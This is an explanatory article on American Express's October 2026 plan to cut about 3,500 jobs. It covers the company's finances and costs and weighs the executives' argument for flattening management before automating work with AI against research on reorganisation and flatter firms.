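# The American Express job cuts of October 2026

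## What did American Express announce?

On 23 October 2026, American Express, the New York card company, told investors that it was reorganising and would eliminate about 5% of its positions worldwide. A spokesperson put the number at about 3,500 jobs. The company also reported its third-quarter results that morning, including record revenue. The chief executive, Stephen Squeri, said the cuts were meant to make the company more agile and efficient, while many news reports described them as AI layoffs.

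### The company and its workforce

American Express was founded in 1850 and does three jobs that the card business usually splits between several firms. It issues cards, as a bank does. It signs up the shops, airlines and restaurants that accept them, which is known as merchant acquiring. It also runs the network that carries the payments, as Visa and Mastercard do for other banks' cards. American Express' *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report filed with the US securities regulator, reports 86.6 million of its own cards in force at the end of the year and $1,670 billion of spending on them during the year. Other institutions had issued a further 66.2 million cards that run on its network. The network ranks fourth in the world by purchase volume, behind Visa, China UnionPay and Mastercard.

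American Express collects a fee from merchants for accepting its cards (the "discount rate"), annual fees from cardholders on many of them, and interest from people who carry a balance. The company says it earns primarily by getting customers to use their cards and only secondarily from finance charges and fees. It courts wealthy customers with travel benefits and personal service, which require staff. Its employees include customer care workers, travel consultants and in-house sales teams, alongside the technology, risk and marketing departments of any large financial firm.

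American Express employed about 76,800 people on 31 December 2025. About 25,900 of them worked in the United States, and about 50,900, or two in three, worked elsewhere.

A company spokesperson told the trade publication Banking Dive that the workforce was roughly 78,000, according to EconoTimes' *American Express Spokesperson Estimates About 3,500 Job Cuts* (2026). If this figure covers the same people as the lower one from the start of the year, American Express had since added about 1,200 employees, or about 1.6%. The spokesperson's figure is rounded and undated, so the true increase could easily be 700 or 1,700. Either way, the company seems to have been growing slowly until it announced the cuts.

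### The morning of 23 October

The reorganisation was under way well before investors heard of it. Squeri said on the day of the announcement that he had asked his executives earlier in the year to reconsider how teams divided up the work, EconoTimes reported. The company also booked the cost in the quarter that ended on 30 September, more than three weeks before the announcement, so it had presumably settled enough of the plan by then to estimate the cost.

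American Express had scheduled its results for about 7:00 a.m. New York time on the 23rd and its conference call with investors for 8:30, so investors could see the restructuring charge in the accounts before the call. *American Express Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), a summary of the results, lists the charge as $336 million before tax. A restructuring charge is the cost of a reorganisation, which a company books at once even if it will pay the money out later. Most of it is usually severance pay. *American Express to cut 3,500 jobs as quarterly costs rise* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the earnings release linked the charge to "efficiency initiatives". An analyst could have guessed from that wording that jobs would be lost, but could hardly have guessed how many.

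On the call, Squeri told investors that the company had taken the charge and expected to eliminate approximately 5% of its positions globally (Rogers, 2026, *American Express to make job cuts as AI revolution ramps up*). He said business was going well, but that American Express needed to become "a more agile and efficient organization" to win in the next few years.

Squeri also said on the call that American Express, like others, was using AI to raise productivity and automate processes. He discussed AI agents too, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of several steps, such as handling a customer's call, with little human direction. The company's annual report mainly discusses agents that shop, finding a product and paying for it on a cardholder's behalf. Squeri was referring to these when he said that agents' transactions were still few in number, a remark Rogers also relays. Shopping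 agents could affect the company's revenue and its competition with other payment firms, whereas agents that answer the telephone could affect how many people it needs to employ. Confusing the two can make the call sound more like an announcement about automation than it was.

The first news stories show that the information came out in pieces. Reuters had a story on the results within minutes. KSL, a Utah broadcaster, posted a copy on its website, *AmEx lifts 2026 profit forecast, plans to cut 5% of workforce* (2026), at 5:03 a.m. Utah time (7:03 in New York) and updated it at 6:48 a.m. (8:48 in New York). The page's address still contains what looks like the original headline, which mentions the profit forecast and affluent customers but not jobs, so the 5% figure was probably added in the update, eighteen minutes after the call was due to start. Also at 8:48 in New York, the Associated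 Press published *American Express profit jumps as customers stick with the $895 Platinum Card* (Sweet, 2026), which covered profits, card fees and spending but not the job cuts.

Neither of these early stories gives the number of job cuts. The figure of 3,500 had appeared by 11:07 a.m. in Daily Voice's *American Express To Slash 3,500 Jobs In Sweeping Restructuring* (2026), a local news item that credits The Wall Street Journal. It was the headline figure from then on.

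### Who said 3,500?

Reports disagree on whether American Express gave investors a number of job cuts. A later version of Associated Press' *American Express profits rise; company plans to cut workforce by 5%* (2026) says the company told investors it would cut 5% of its workforce, "or about 3,500 employees". Read literally, this means the company gave the number on the call. EconoTimes explicitly states that Squeri gave the percentage but no job count on the call, and that the spokesperson separately gave Banking Dive the 3,500 estimate later that Friday.

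The second account is more likely. It is secondhand, but its author set out to establish who had said what, whereas the agency's sentence may combine two facts that the reporter learned separately. Descriptions of the call also support the second account. Rogers and AlphaSense's *American Express Co Earnings* both give the 5% but no number of jobs. The latter is a research vendor's digest of the call, a weak source by itself but useful as a check. The company could still have given the Journal the same estimate directly.

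Squeri gave investors only an approximate share, in a statement that the company's lawyers will have reviewed. The number is a spokesperson's estimate to a reporter. It is still the company's own figure, and there is no reason to think it wrong, but it is slightly less reliable than Squeri's statement.

### Why 5% and 3,500 do not match

Set against either figure for the workforce, 3,500 jobs come to less than 5%.

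| Workforce | 5% of it | 3,500 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 76,800 (31 December 2025) | 3,840 | 4.6% |
| about 78,000 (October 2026) | 3,900 | 4.5% |

The 3,500 cuts fall short of 5% of the workforce by 340 jobs on the older headcount and 400 on the newer one. EconoTimes calculated the 400 figure and pointed out the mismatch, but most outlets did not. Ingham, for instance, describes the 3,500 as around 5% of a workforce of 78,000. American Express has not explained the gap, so what follows is conjecture.

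Rounding could explain the whole discrepancy. Squeri said "approximately", and if he was rounding to the nearest whole per cent, the real share could be anything from 4.5% to 5.5%. Cutting 3,500 jobs out of 76,800 is 4.56%, which falls within that range. Out of 78,000 it is 4.49%, just below the range, but the spokesperson's figures were round numbers too, and a true total of 3,520 jobs would bring the share within it.

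Vacancies could also explain the gap, since Squeri spoke of positions, which can be vacant. If the 5% covers every post the company means to abolish, and the 3,500 only the filled ones, then some 340 to 400 of the abolished posts would be vacant. The number would be somewhat higher if the company also counted vacancies in its total, as it should. With 80,000 positions, for example, 5% would be 4,000, of which 500 would be vacant.

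Other explanations require more guesswork. The 3,500 figure is exactly 5% of 70,000, so the company may have excluded some staff from the workforce total it used. Or the 5% may be a gross figure and the 3,500 a net one that allows for new posts created by the reorganisation. No public statement supports either explanation. Rounding requires the fewest assumptions and is the best guess, but the possibility of vacancies still matters because it affects how many people actually lose a job.

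For most purposes, a gap of 400 is small in a company of this size. But it makes the 5% figure too imprecise to establish a job count of 3,840 or 3,900, or to compare American Express exactly with another employer.

### What the company left out

American Express did not say which teams or places would lose jobs, or when. According to EconoTimes, the spokesperson declined to give any details beyond the two numbers. On 27 October, Ingham reported that the company still had not said whether the cuts would affect its 1,500 staff in London.

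American Express did not say which countries the cuts would affect, and most of its staff work outside the United States. If the company spread 3,500 cuts in proportion to its workforce at the end of 2025, about 1,180 would fall in the United States and about 2,320 abroad, with perhaps 70 in London. The actual split would probably differ, because a reorganisation that changes how teams divide their work is unlikely to affect every office equally. The effect on employees would also vary by country, because notice periods and severance rules differ. Where local law requires official layoff notices, they may show where some of the cuts fall.

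It is just as unclear which departments the cuts affect. American Express has four main businesses, along with its corporate functions: consumer cards in the United States, services for companies, cards in other countries, and the merchant and network business. The 3,500 jobs could come mostly from one of these five groups or from all of them. The breakdown is especially important for judging what part AI played, because a cut among people who answer customers' calls would suggest a different cause from a cut among middle managers or in the finance department.

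The company has also not said how many people it will dismiss. It can eliminate a position by laying off the person who holds it, by abolishing a vacant post, or by not replacing someone who leaves, which is called attrition. Attrition can shrink a large employer quickly. If, for illustration, one in ten American Express employees left in an ordinary year, that would be 7,800 people, and a complete stop to hiring would reduce headcount by 3,500 in less than six months without any dismissals. The restructuring charge is a reason to doubt that the company is relying on attrition alone, because people who resign do not normally collect severance, but it does not show how many positions will be eliminated in each way.

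Without a timetable, it is hard to tell how the cuts will affect the company's size. If all 3,500 jobs went and nothing else changed, headcount would fall from about 78,000 to about 74,500. That is only 2,300, or 3%, below the level at the end of 2025, because headcount grew earlier in 2026. According to EconoTimes, Squeri said the new structure should leave more resources for investment in the business, and some of that investment could go into hiring. He did not say whether the company plans to shrink by 3,500 people or to add jobs in some areas while cutting 3,500 in others.

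## Why cut jobs in a record quarter, and what does it cost?

American Express was not short of money when it announced the cuts. Revenue for July to September 2026 rose 9% to $20.06 billion, and net income rose 28% to $3.71 billion, or $5.42 a share, according to Morningstar's *American Express Raises Profit Outlook on Increased Member Spending* (2026). That quarter, the company returned $2.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, AlphaSense reports. The $336 million restructuring charge is about 15% of the amount returned to shareholders.

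The quarter was weaker than it looks from these figures, though. Most of the jump in profit came from selling a stake in a travel company, and without that sale costs would have grown faster than revenue. Cutting 3,500 jobs would probably save around $400 million a year, less than 1% of what American Express spends.

### How fast were costs growing?

Expenses were $14.5 billion, up 9% from a year earlier, so they seem to have grown about as fast as revenue. But if the company subtracted its $982 million gain on the travel stake from expenses, costs other than the gain rose by more than 9%.

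There are few places in the accounts where the gain could appear. The second-quarter income statement that American Express filed with the SEC, the US securities regulator, has no separate line for gains on sales, only lines for revenue, credit losses, expenses and pre-tax income. The gain is unlikely to be in revenue, because taking it out would leave about $19.1 billion. That is less than second-quarter revenue and under 4% more than a year before, although spending on the company's cards had risen 8%.

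The company almost certainly subtracted the gain from expenses rather than reporting it on a separate line. At a tax rate of about 19% (the second quarter's rate, reduced for a one-off tax benefit), net income of $3.71 billion implies pre-tax income of about $4.6 billion. If the gain were on a separate line, credit losses would have to be about $2 billion to produce that result, nearly double the second quarter's $1.08 billion, yet 24/7 Wall St. reports that credit performance improved. If the gain was subtracted from expenses, credit losses come to about $1 billion, as one would expect.

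Expenses a year earlier were about $13.3 billion. A rough estimate of underlying growth from that figure should exclude the gain and two unusual costs, the restructuring charge and an increase in legal reserves (money set aside for fines and lawsuits). AlphaSense puts the increase at $0.51 a share, or roughly $350 million.

| Third-quarter expenses | $ billion | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
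| As reported | 14.5 | 9% |
| With the gain added back | 15.5 | 16% |
| Also without the restructuring charge | 15.1 | 14% |
| Also without the higher legal reserves | 14.8 | 11% |

Underlying costs therefore grew by 11% to 14%, depending on whether the legal reserves count as an ordinary cost of business, and in either case grew faster than revenue. Expenses also grew faster than revenue in the second quarter, by 12% compared with 10%.

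### Rewards and benefits drove the increase

The second-quarter accounts show which costs were rising.

| Expense, $ million | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card Member rewards | 4,618 | 5,051 | 433 |
| Card Member services | 1,301 | 1,949 | 648 |
| Business development | 1,589 | 1,755 | 166 |
| Marketing | 1,555 | 1,650 | 95 |
| Salaries and employee benefits | 2,152 | 2,344 | 192 |
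| Other | 1,686 | 1,733 | 47 |
| Total | 12,901 | 14,482 | 1,581 |

Rewards, the points that customers earn by spending, and Card Member services, which are benefits such as airport lounges, together account for 68% of the increase in expenses. Pay accounts for 12%. Sweet (2026), in *American Express Q2 profit rises driven by higher spending and fewer delinquencies*, attributed the higher expenses to marketing and to refreshes of the company's cards. The refreshes mattered far more by these figures, since marketing contributed only 6%.

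The most important refresh was the Platinum Card's in 2025, when American Express added benefits and raised the annual fee from $695 to $895. Sweet reports that nearly all the customers moved to the new terms have kept the card. Card fees in the third quarter were more than $400 million higher than a year earlier, so customers are paying for some of the new benefits.

Rewards and benefits probably drove the third-quarter increase too. Pay and "other" expenses totaled $4.02 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to opencapital.sh's *Salaries and employee benefits and other operating expenses*. Excluding the unusual items, if they grew 6%, as in the second quarter, they added about $250 million. Underlying expenses rose by about $1.5 billion, which leaves about $1.25 billion for rewards, benefits, payments to partners and marketing.

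This pressure should now ease, because from the fourth quarter the company will compare its costs with a period that already includes the new Platinum benefits. Squeri expects growth in customer costs to slow to roughly its rate before the refresh, according to *American Express Co ($AXP) Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, a summary of his remarks. American Express therefore announced the job cuts just as it expected its largest source of cost growth to subside.

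### How the travel stake paid for the cuts

American Express owned about 30% of Global Business Travel Group, which arranges travel for companies. In May, American Express (2026) announced that it would sell the stake as part of a takeover of the whole business. It expected to receive about $1.5 billion and to record a pre-tax gain of about $975 million, which it had not included in its profit forecast for the year. The gain is the amount by which the proceeds exceed the stake's value in the accounts.

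American Express also reports adjusted earnings per share, which leave out items it regards as one-off. For this quarter it left out both the gain and the restructuring charge, which took the figure from $5.42 to $4.68. Its pre-tax amounts can be converted into approximate amounts per share. The company had about 675 million shares in July, according to its second-quarter filing (American Express), and the 74-cent difference implies a tax rate of about 23% on the two items combined. Applying that rate to each gives:

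| | Per share |
|---|---|
| Reported earnings | $5.42 |
| Remove the gain ($982 million before tax) | −$1.12 |
| Add back the restructuring charge ($336 million before tax) | +$0.38 |
| Adjusted earnings | $4.68 |

The two middle figures are estimates, since the actual tax rates on the gain and the charge may differ. Adjusted earnings rose 13%, which is good but well below the 31% rise in reported earnings per share.

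Management told investors it had used the gain partly for the restructuring and partly to support long-term growth, AlphaSense reports. The charge equaled about a third of the gain. In cash terms, the sale brought in more than four times the cost of the restructuring. The gain also offset the charge's effect on reported earnings, which without the sale would have been about $4.30 a share, only 4% higher than a year earlier.

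This helps explain why the company acted in such a good quarter. It had known since May that a large gain was probably coming, and companies often book unpleasant costs alongside a windfall. But the gain does not explain why American Express wanted fewer positions, and the company could have afforded the charge without selling anything.

The sale also makes the new profit forecast look better. American Express raised its full-year forecast from $17.30–$17.90 a share to $18.30–$18.60. On the adjusted basis, the new range is $17.60–$17.90, which raises the bottom by 30 cents and leaves the top unchanged. The rest of the increase comes from the gain, net of the charge.

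### What does each job cost, and what might it save?

The $336 million charge works out to $96,000 for each of the 3,500 jobs. American Express spent $9.016 billion on salaries and benefits in 2025, according to edgar.tools' *AMERICAN EXPRESS CO*, a compilation of its annual accounts. That is about $117,400 for each of the 76,800 people it employed at the end of that year, so the charge equals about ten months of average pay and benefits per job.

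That is a lot for an average severance payment. Severance usually rises with salary and length of service, so the figure would fit a cut that falls heavily on senior or long-serving staff. But the charge may also include other costs, such as consultants' fees or leases on offices the company no longer needs. The average cost per dismissal would also be higher if some of the 3,500 jobs disappeared through attrition. If a fifth did, the company would be spending $120,000 on each person it dismissed.

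AlphaSense's digest of the call mentions no savings target. Multiplying 3,500 jobs by average pay and benefits gives a simple estimate of $411 million a year in savings before tax. At that rate, the company would recover the charge in about ten months.

The estimate assumes that:

- somebody held each of the 3,500 jobs, and the company does not refill them or pay contractors or software suppliers to do the work instead;
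- the people leaving cost the company as much as its average employee did in 2025;
- the whole charge relates to these jobs;
- the payback period starts when people come off the payroll, which may be months after the announcement where notice periods are long.

The second assumption matters most. Many of the employees outside the United States presumably work in countries where pay is lower, while managers cost more than the average employee in any country. The low and high figures below are illustrations, not company data.

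| Pay and benefits per job | Saving per year | Share of 2025 expenses | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $210 million | 0.4% | 19 months |
| $117,400 (company average) | $411 million | 0.8% | 10 months |
| $200,000 | $700 million | 1.3% | 6 months |

The savings cover the cost of the cuts fairly quickly in all three cases. If the company spent half the savings on new staff elsewhere, each payback period would double, and even the longest would be just over three years.

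### Is saving money a good enough explanation?

The cuts would do little to control total costs. The company's expenses rose by $5.3 billion in 2025, from $47.9 billion to $53.2 billion. A saving of $411 million would offset about four weeks of growth at that pace. It is also less than the increase in spending on Card Member services in the second quarter of 2026 alone. If the company mainly wanted to slow its spending, it would gain more by trimming the Platinum Card's benefits, though it would risk losing the customers who pay for them.

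The cost explanation is stronger if one looks only at pay. Salaries and benefits came to $4,826 million in the first half of 2026, 13% more than a year earlier, while revenue rose 11%. Cutting payroll, unlike cutting rewards, takes nothing directly from cardholders. But pay had fallen as a share of revenue, from 14.7% in 2021 to 12.5% in 2025, while Card Member services rose from 4.7% to 8.4%.

The savings would also matter more for profit than for expenses. After tax at 23%, $411 million is about $0.47 a share, or between 2% and 3% of this year's adjusted earnings. American Express aims to increase earnings per share by a mid-teens percentage each year, and the savings would supply nearly a fifth of that growth for one year. They would not add to growth again the next year, because earnings would start from the higher level.

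But Squeri presented the savings as money for investment, not as extra profit, and if the company spends everything it saves, expenses will not fall. Management also did not rely on the cuts when it discussed future earnings. According to AlphaSense, it said that slower growth in customer costs would support its mid-teens target. The savings probably played some part in the decision, but the cuts look more like a way to move money from some jobs to other uses than a response to rising costs. Squeri described the plan that way too, though a chief executive has an obvious reason to prefer that description.

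### How did investors respond?

The share price fell 3.7% after the results, even though adjusted earnings beat analysts' average forecast of $4.48 by 20 cents. The 3.7% figure is best treated as approximate because its only source here is an automated summary, FN2's *American Express Company earnings overview*.

Investors had other reasons to sell. Revenue was slightly below the $20.12 billion that analysts had forecast, and the company had not raised the top of its adjusted profit forecast. The results, the forecast and the job cuts all came out within a couple of hours, so the share price cannot show what investors thought of the cuts alone. It does suggest that they did not expect the cuts to add much to profit. If they had expected American Express to keep the whole $0.47 a share, that alone might have lifted the price by 2% or 3%.

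Analysts do not seem to have focused on the cuts either. AlphaSense's digest covers competition for wealthy customers, the cost of rewards and shopping by AI agents at some length, but mentions the restructuring mainly as a use for the gain. FN2 reasonably lists "restructuring execution" among the risks to watch, since a reorganisation can disrupt work for months before it saves any money.

### The October penalty

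One risk in cutting staff was already public. On 8 October, fifteen days before the announcement, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US regulator of national banks, fined American Express' bank $350 million for failings in its controls against money laundering. *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026) relays the regulator's finding that the bank had failed to properly identify and report about $13 billion of suspected laundering over the past decade. The suspected method was trade-based laundering, in which criminals disguise the movement of money as payment for goods.

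The OCC attributed the failings partly to inadequate resources, "including staff without sufficient expertise", and to weak training, testing and internal controls. It also issued a cease-and-desist order, a binding instruction to correct the failings. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) announced its own enforcement action against the parent company on the same day.

The penalty is close in size to the restructuring charge but separate from it. American Express excluded the charge from adjusted earnings but included the higher legal reserves, which were probably for the penalty. Assuming no tax relief, as is usual with government fines, $350 million spread over 675 million shares is $0.52 per share, close to the $0.51 that AlphaSense reports for the reserves. A tax benefit and a change to the company's credit-loss models offset the reserves, so they did not reduce adjusted earnings overall.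 There is no sign that the fine prompted the job cuts, which Squeri had set in motion earlier in the year.

The findings concern one function, so they don't show that American Express has too few employees in general. A company can have too few investigators and too many managers at the same time. But the findings make some cuts riskier than others. Checking customers' identities and following up suspicious payments depend on technology, operations and internal audit as well as the compliance department, so losing experienced people in any of these could make it harder to satisfy the regulators. American Express has not said whether it will exempt these teams.

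American Express may well have to hire people to correct the failings. Management said it did not expect the cost to affect its 2027 forecast, according to AlphaSense, which suggests that the cost is manageable. For example, 500 more compliance staff at average pay would cost about $59 million a year, or a seventh of the estimated savings from the job cuts.

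## How is removing managers meant to prepare the company for AI?

American Express is cutting jobs partly to save money, but its chief financial officer, Christophe Le Caillec, also said the company should simplify its organisation before automating more of its work. It therefore plans to remove managers now and get most of the benefit from AI later. Research supports reorganising work when a new technology arrives, but there is much less support for reorganising first, or for assuming that a flatter hierarchy is the right change.

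### What the two executives said

Squeri said the cuts came from the review he had begun earlier in the year. On the call, he said he had asked his senior leaders to find ways to "streamline their organizations" (Sellers, 2026, *Amex slashes 5% as it strips out management layers*). He wanted them to focus their teams on the most critical work and to remove management layers that slowed decisions. A management layer is one level of managers between the chief executive and employees who manage no one. None of these instructions depends on AI.

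Le Caillec told CNBC that the restructuring was meant to make the company "leaner, more agile, and also to prepare for AI", as quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *Amex to cut 5 per cent of workforce 'to prepare for AI'* (2026). He explained that "you don't want to automate processes that are not optimally structured". The company would therefore cut layers of management and have more people report directly to each manager, so that it could automate "in the coming quarters and the coming years".

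| | Squeri, on the call | Le Caillec, to CNBC |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the cuts | Agility, efficiency, faster decisions, more to invest | A leaner, more agile company that is ready for AI |
| AI at the company | Already raises productivity and automates processes | Will automate more once the structure is simpler |
| Link between AI and the cuts | None in the remarks quoted | The cuts prepare for automation |
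| AI already does the leavers' work | Not said in the remarks quoted | Not said in the remarks quoted |

The last row is based on what journalists chose to quote. But reporters would be very unlikely to leave out a statement that AI had already replaced 3,500 people, because it would have been such major news. Le Caillec's wording also suggests that this had not happened, since he described the automation as something still to come.

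Squeri said that the company was already using AI to become more efficient, so AI may have reduced the need for some staff. *How AI is changing work at Amex* (Adams, 2026) reports that he said in July that American Express was adding fewer customer service representatives. But that remark was about hiring, not eliminating existing jobs, and nothing ties it to the restructuring.

Some coverage mixed up the two accounts. Canadian HR Reporter opens by reporting that Squeri said the company was reorganising to make greater use of AI internally, but the quotations that support this come from Le Caillec. According to the same article, Squeri spent about ten minutes of his prepared remarks on AI, mostly on personalising offers and services for cardholders. A reporter could easily have connected those remarks with the job cuts announced on the same call.

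The accounts are still compatible. According to CIO Dive, Squeri had described AI in his annual letter to shareholders as a "structural shift" in how colleagues work, so he may well have had it in mind when he ordered the review. On the first-quarter call, he also predicted "a tremendous creation of new jobs", according to Digital Transactions' *Why AmEx Is Going Full Steam Ahead in AI*. This forecast was about the economy and did not commit American Express to keeping its own headcount.

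### Fewer layers and wider spans

The first two steps of the plan, removing layers and widening spans, lead to each other. When a company removes a layer, the people who reported to it move to other managers, whose spans widen. If every manager takes on more people, the company needs fewer managers and eventually fewer layers.

Suppose a division has 10,000 front-line staff and its head reports to the chief executive. Every manager has at most five direct reports in one version and at most eight in the other.

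| Managers at each layer | Span of five | Span of eight |
|---|---|---|
| First (manage front-line staff) | 2,000 | 1,250 |
| Second | 400 | 157 |
| Third | 80 | 20 |
| Fourth | 16 | 3 |
| Fifth | 4 | 1 |
| Sixth | 1 | none |
| Total | 2,501 | 1,431 |

Raising the number of direct reports per manager from five to eight eliminates 1,070 management jobs, or 43% of the managers and nearly 9% of the division's total staff, but shortens the chain of command by only one step. Of those jobs, 750 are in the first layer, which supervises front-line staff. A plan that executives describe as removing layers can therefore mostly mean giving team leaders bigger teams.

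The same arithmetic gives a rough test of whether American Express could be cutting only managers. Everyone except the person at the top has one manager, so the number of managers is about the total workforce divided by the average span. If the average span were five, the company's 78,000 employees would include 15,600 managers, and removing 3,500 of them would raise the span modestly, to a little over six. If the average span were eight, there would be 9,750 managers, and the same cut would raise it to about twelve. American Express has not published its spans, so the people cut could all be managers, but this is less plausible the wider its spans already were.

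The example doesn't account for how spans vary with the work. Someone who leads a call-center team doing similar tasks can supervise more people than someone who leads a few fraud specialists. A company may also move some managers into front-line jobs, which removes the management post but keeps the person. Many managers also do part of their team's work, such as taking over a difficult complaint, and somebody else has to do it when they leave. The example doesn't involve AI either, so the division would cut the same number of jobs if it never automated anything.

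### How would this help automation?

The third step is to automate, which Le Caillec argues should come last. For example, a large refund might need approval from a team leader, a department manager and a regional manager. To automate that process as it stands, the company would have to build software that requests and records all three approvals. If it first decides that one approval is enough, it has less to build and customers wait less.

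This is an old idea in management. Michael Hammer made the case in *Reengineering Work* (1990), a *Harvard Business Review* article subtitled "Don't Automate, Obliterate". His main example was Ford's accounts payable department in North America, which employed more than 500 people. Ford had hoped to cut about 20% of them by computerising the existing work. Then its managers noticed that Mazda, though smaller, did the job with five people. Ford stopped waiting for suppliers' invoices, paid when the goods arrived, and cut the department's staff by 75%.

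Hammer advocated redesign and picked a striking success, so the example shows what is possible but gives little evidence of the usual result. It also fits the American Express plan imperfectly, because Ford changed a process, the steps by which work gets done, whereas Le Caillec described changes to the hierarchy. Removing the regional manager speeds up refunds only if the company also abolishes the third approval. If that approval passes to a manager who now has eight direct reports, refunds could take longer. Ford also redesigned the work around a particular technology, a database that loading dock staff could check when a delivery came in, rather than finishing the redesign before choosing one.

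### Research on reorganising around new technology

*Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), by Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, used a survey of work practices and records of computer spending at several hundred large US firms. It found that computers added more to output in firms that also let employees and teams make more decisions and employed more skilled workers. This supports Le Caillec's view that structure affects what a company gets from technology. But the study measured work practices only once, in the mid-1990s, so it could not show which change should come first. The structural change that helped was also delegation, and a company can remove managers without delegating any decisions.

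When a firm reorganises, its productivity dips at first and later rises above its old level, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, attributes much of the dip to measurement. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. If ten of them spend a year redesigning the work, output falls to 90 and the firm looks 10% less productive, because its accounts do not count the new design as something it produced. When the design later raises output, the firm looks unusually productive, because the accounts never recorded the investment. The paper estimates that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures showed, after adjusting for such hidden investment related to computers and software.

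In the J-curve model, productivity rises after an initial dip because the firm has invested in new processes, training and software. Severance pay is not an investment in any of these, so American Express could go through the dip, as teams adjust to new managers, and see no later rise unless it also spends money on redesigning the work. The model therefore doesn't excuse every disappointing result after a restructuring. Squeri's promise to invest the savings matters more to the AI argument than the number of layers removed.

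Kristina McElheran and colleagues looked for the same pattern with AI in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). They used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found that adopting AI for industrial uses reduced productivity and profits in the short run. Firms that had adopted it before 2017 and survived grew faster later. The losses were concentrated in older businesses. Among older plants, about a third of the loss came from abandoning structured management practices such as setting targets and tracking performance.

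That last result should worry a company that is removing managers to prepare for AI, because managers usually keep such routines going. It does not transfer directly, since the study covers factories and its data end before current AI systems. Still, the study comes closer to testing Le Caillec's argument than the earlier work on computers does, and it suggests that a firm adopting AI can hurt itself by weakening its management at the wrong time.

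### What happens in flatter companies?

Sellers cites a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which 41% of employees said their organisation had cut management layers. The survey doesn't show how well this worked.

The usual argument for removing managers is speed, which is also what Squeri wanted. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf documented an earlier wave of flattening in *The Flattening Firm* (2006), using job descriptions and reporting lines from more than 300 large US firms. Between 1986 and 1998, the average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from four to seven, and the number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by about a quarter. Wulf later drew on interviews and data on how top executives spent their time, and concluded in *The Flattened Firm* (2012) that flattening often moved decisions up to the top instead of down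 to the people closer to customers. If that happened at American Express, a request would go through fewer people but might wait longer for a decision from the top.

Management layers can also be useful. *Productivity and Organization in Portuguese Firms* (Caliendo et al., 2020) matched firms' employment records with data on the quantities they produced. When a firm added a management layer in response to changes such as higher demand, the amount it produced from given inputs rose by about 6%. The paper attributes this to specialised managers, who can deal with unusual problems and leave everyone else to the routine ones. American Express is removing layers while its revenue is growing, the opposite of what these firms did. That could still be sensible if it had added too many layers in the past, but the Portuguese evidence gives no general reason to expect a gain from removing them.

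Managers with more people to supervise have less time for each of them. A manager who spends ten hours a week with individual members of the team can give each of five people two hours, but each of eight people only an hour and a quarter. Jody Hoffer Gittell's *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination, and Flight Departure Performance* (2001) compared the teams that prepare aircraft for departure at nine sites, and found that teams whose supervisors had fewer people to look after coordinated and performed better. Those supervisors had time to work alongside their teams and coach them, whereas supervisors with more people tended to become remote. Nine sites is a small sample, and the airports that gave each supervisor fewer people may have been better run in other ways. But the comparison with American Express is reasonable, because its customer service also depends on people in different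 roles solving a problem quickly together.

Which managers stay may matter as much as how many. *The Value of Bosses* (Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton, 2015) followed about 24,000 workers and nearly 2,000 supervisors at a large service company. Because workers changed supervisors often, it could compare the same person's output under different supervisors. Replacing a supervisor from the worst tenth with one from the best tenth raised a team's output by roughly as much as adding one worker to a team of nine. A company that removed its weakest managers and gave their teams to its best ones could therefore gain, even though the remaining managers would have larger teams. But it would need to know which managers were best and which were weakest, and the best ones might be worse with larger teams.

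Evidence on promotion is less direct. Fewer management posts mean fewer chances of promotion, and Sellers warns, without citing a study, that flattening shrinks the pool of future leaders. In *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets* (2023), Nicola Bianchi and colleagues examined a similar blockage after an Italian pension reform forced older workers to delay retirement. Those workers' younger coworkers won fewer promotions, and their wages grew more slowly. The blockage at American Express could last longer, because the posts will be eliminated rather than held by people who will eventually retire. The company has not said how it will support managers with larger teams or what will replace the lost career steps.

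### The case for using AI first

The opposite view is that American Express should learn from using AI before it reorganises, because it cannot yet know which managers it will need. The standard historical example is electricity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (Paul David, 1990) describes how factory owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that drove every machine through the same shafts and belts. They later gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory around the flow of work, and large productivity gains did not come until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. An owner who had rearranged the factory in 1890 would probably have got the layout wrong. But owners who never rearranged it missed most of the gain, so the example is also an argument against waiting too long.

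Different technologies can also call for different structures. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, compared American and European manufacturers. Software that gave people better information was associated with more independence for workers and plant managers and with more employees reporting to each manager. Technology that made communication easier was associated with less independence, since people could more readily refer questions upward. AI could have either effect. An assistant that answers employees' questions would make it workable for each manager to supervise more people, but then it makes sense to introduce the assistant first.

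There is some evidence from customer support that AI can reduce supervisory work. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,172 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, with larger gains for the less experienced. An earlier version of the paper also reported that customers asked to speak to a manager less often. A company that saw such a fall in its own call centers could measure how much supervisory work had gone before it removed any supervisors. If it removes them first, it has to guess how many it still needs, and if it cuts too many, it has to rehire. The research firm Gartner has predicted that half the companies that cut staff because of AI will be rehiring for similar work by 2027, according to Canadian HR Reporter.

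Le Caillec has the reasonable reply that managers seldom volunteer to abolish their own posts, so a company that waits to learn from using AI which layers are unnecessary may wait a long time and meanwhile pay to automate approvals that nobody needs. American Express also has some experience with AI. Squeri told shareholders in the letter that CIO Dive describes that the company had explored "hundreds of AI use cases" over the past few years. If his executives used what they learned from those projects to choose which layers to remove, the company has in effect followed both approaches, but neither Squeri nor Le Caillec has said that they did.

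## What AI does American Express use, and whose work does it change?

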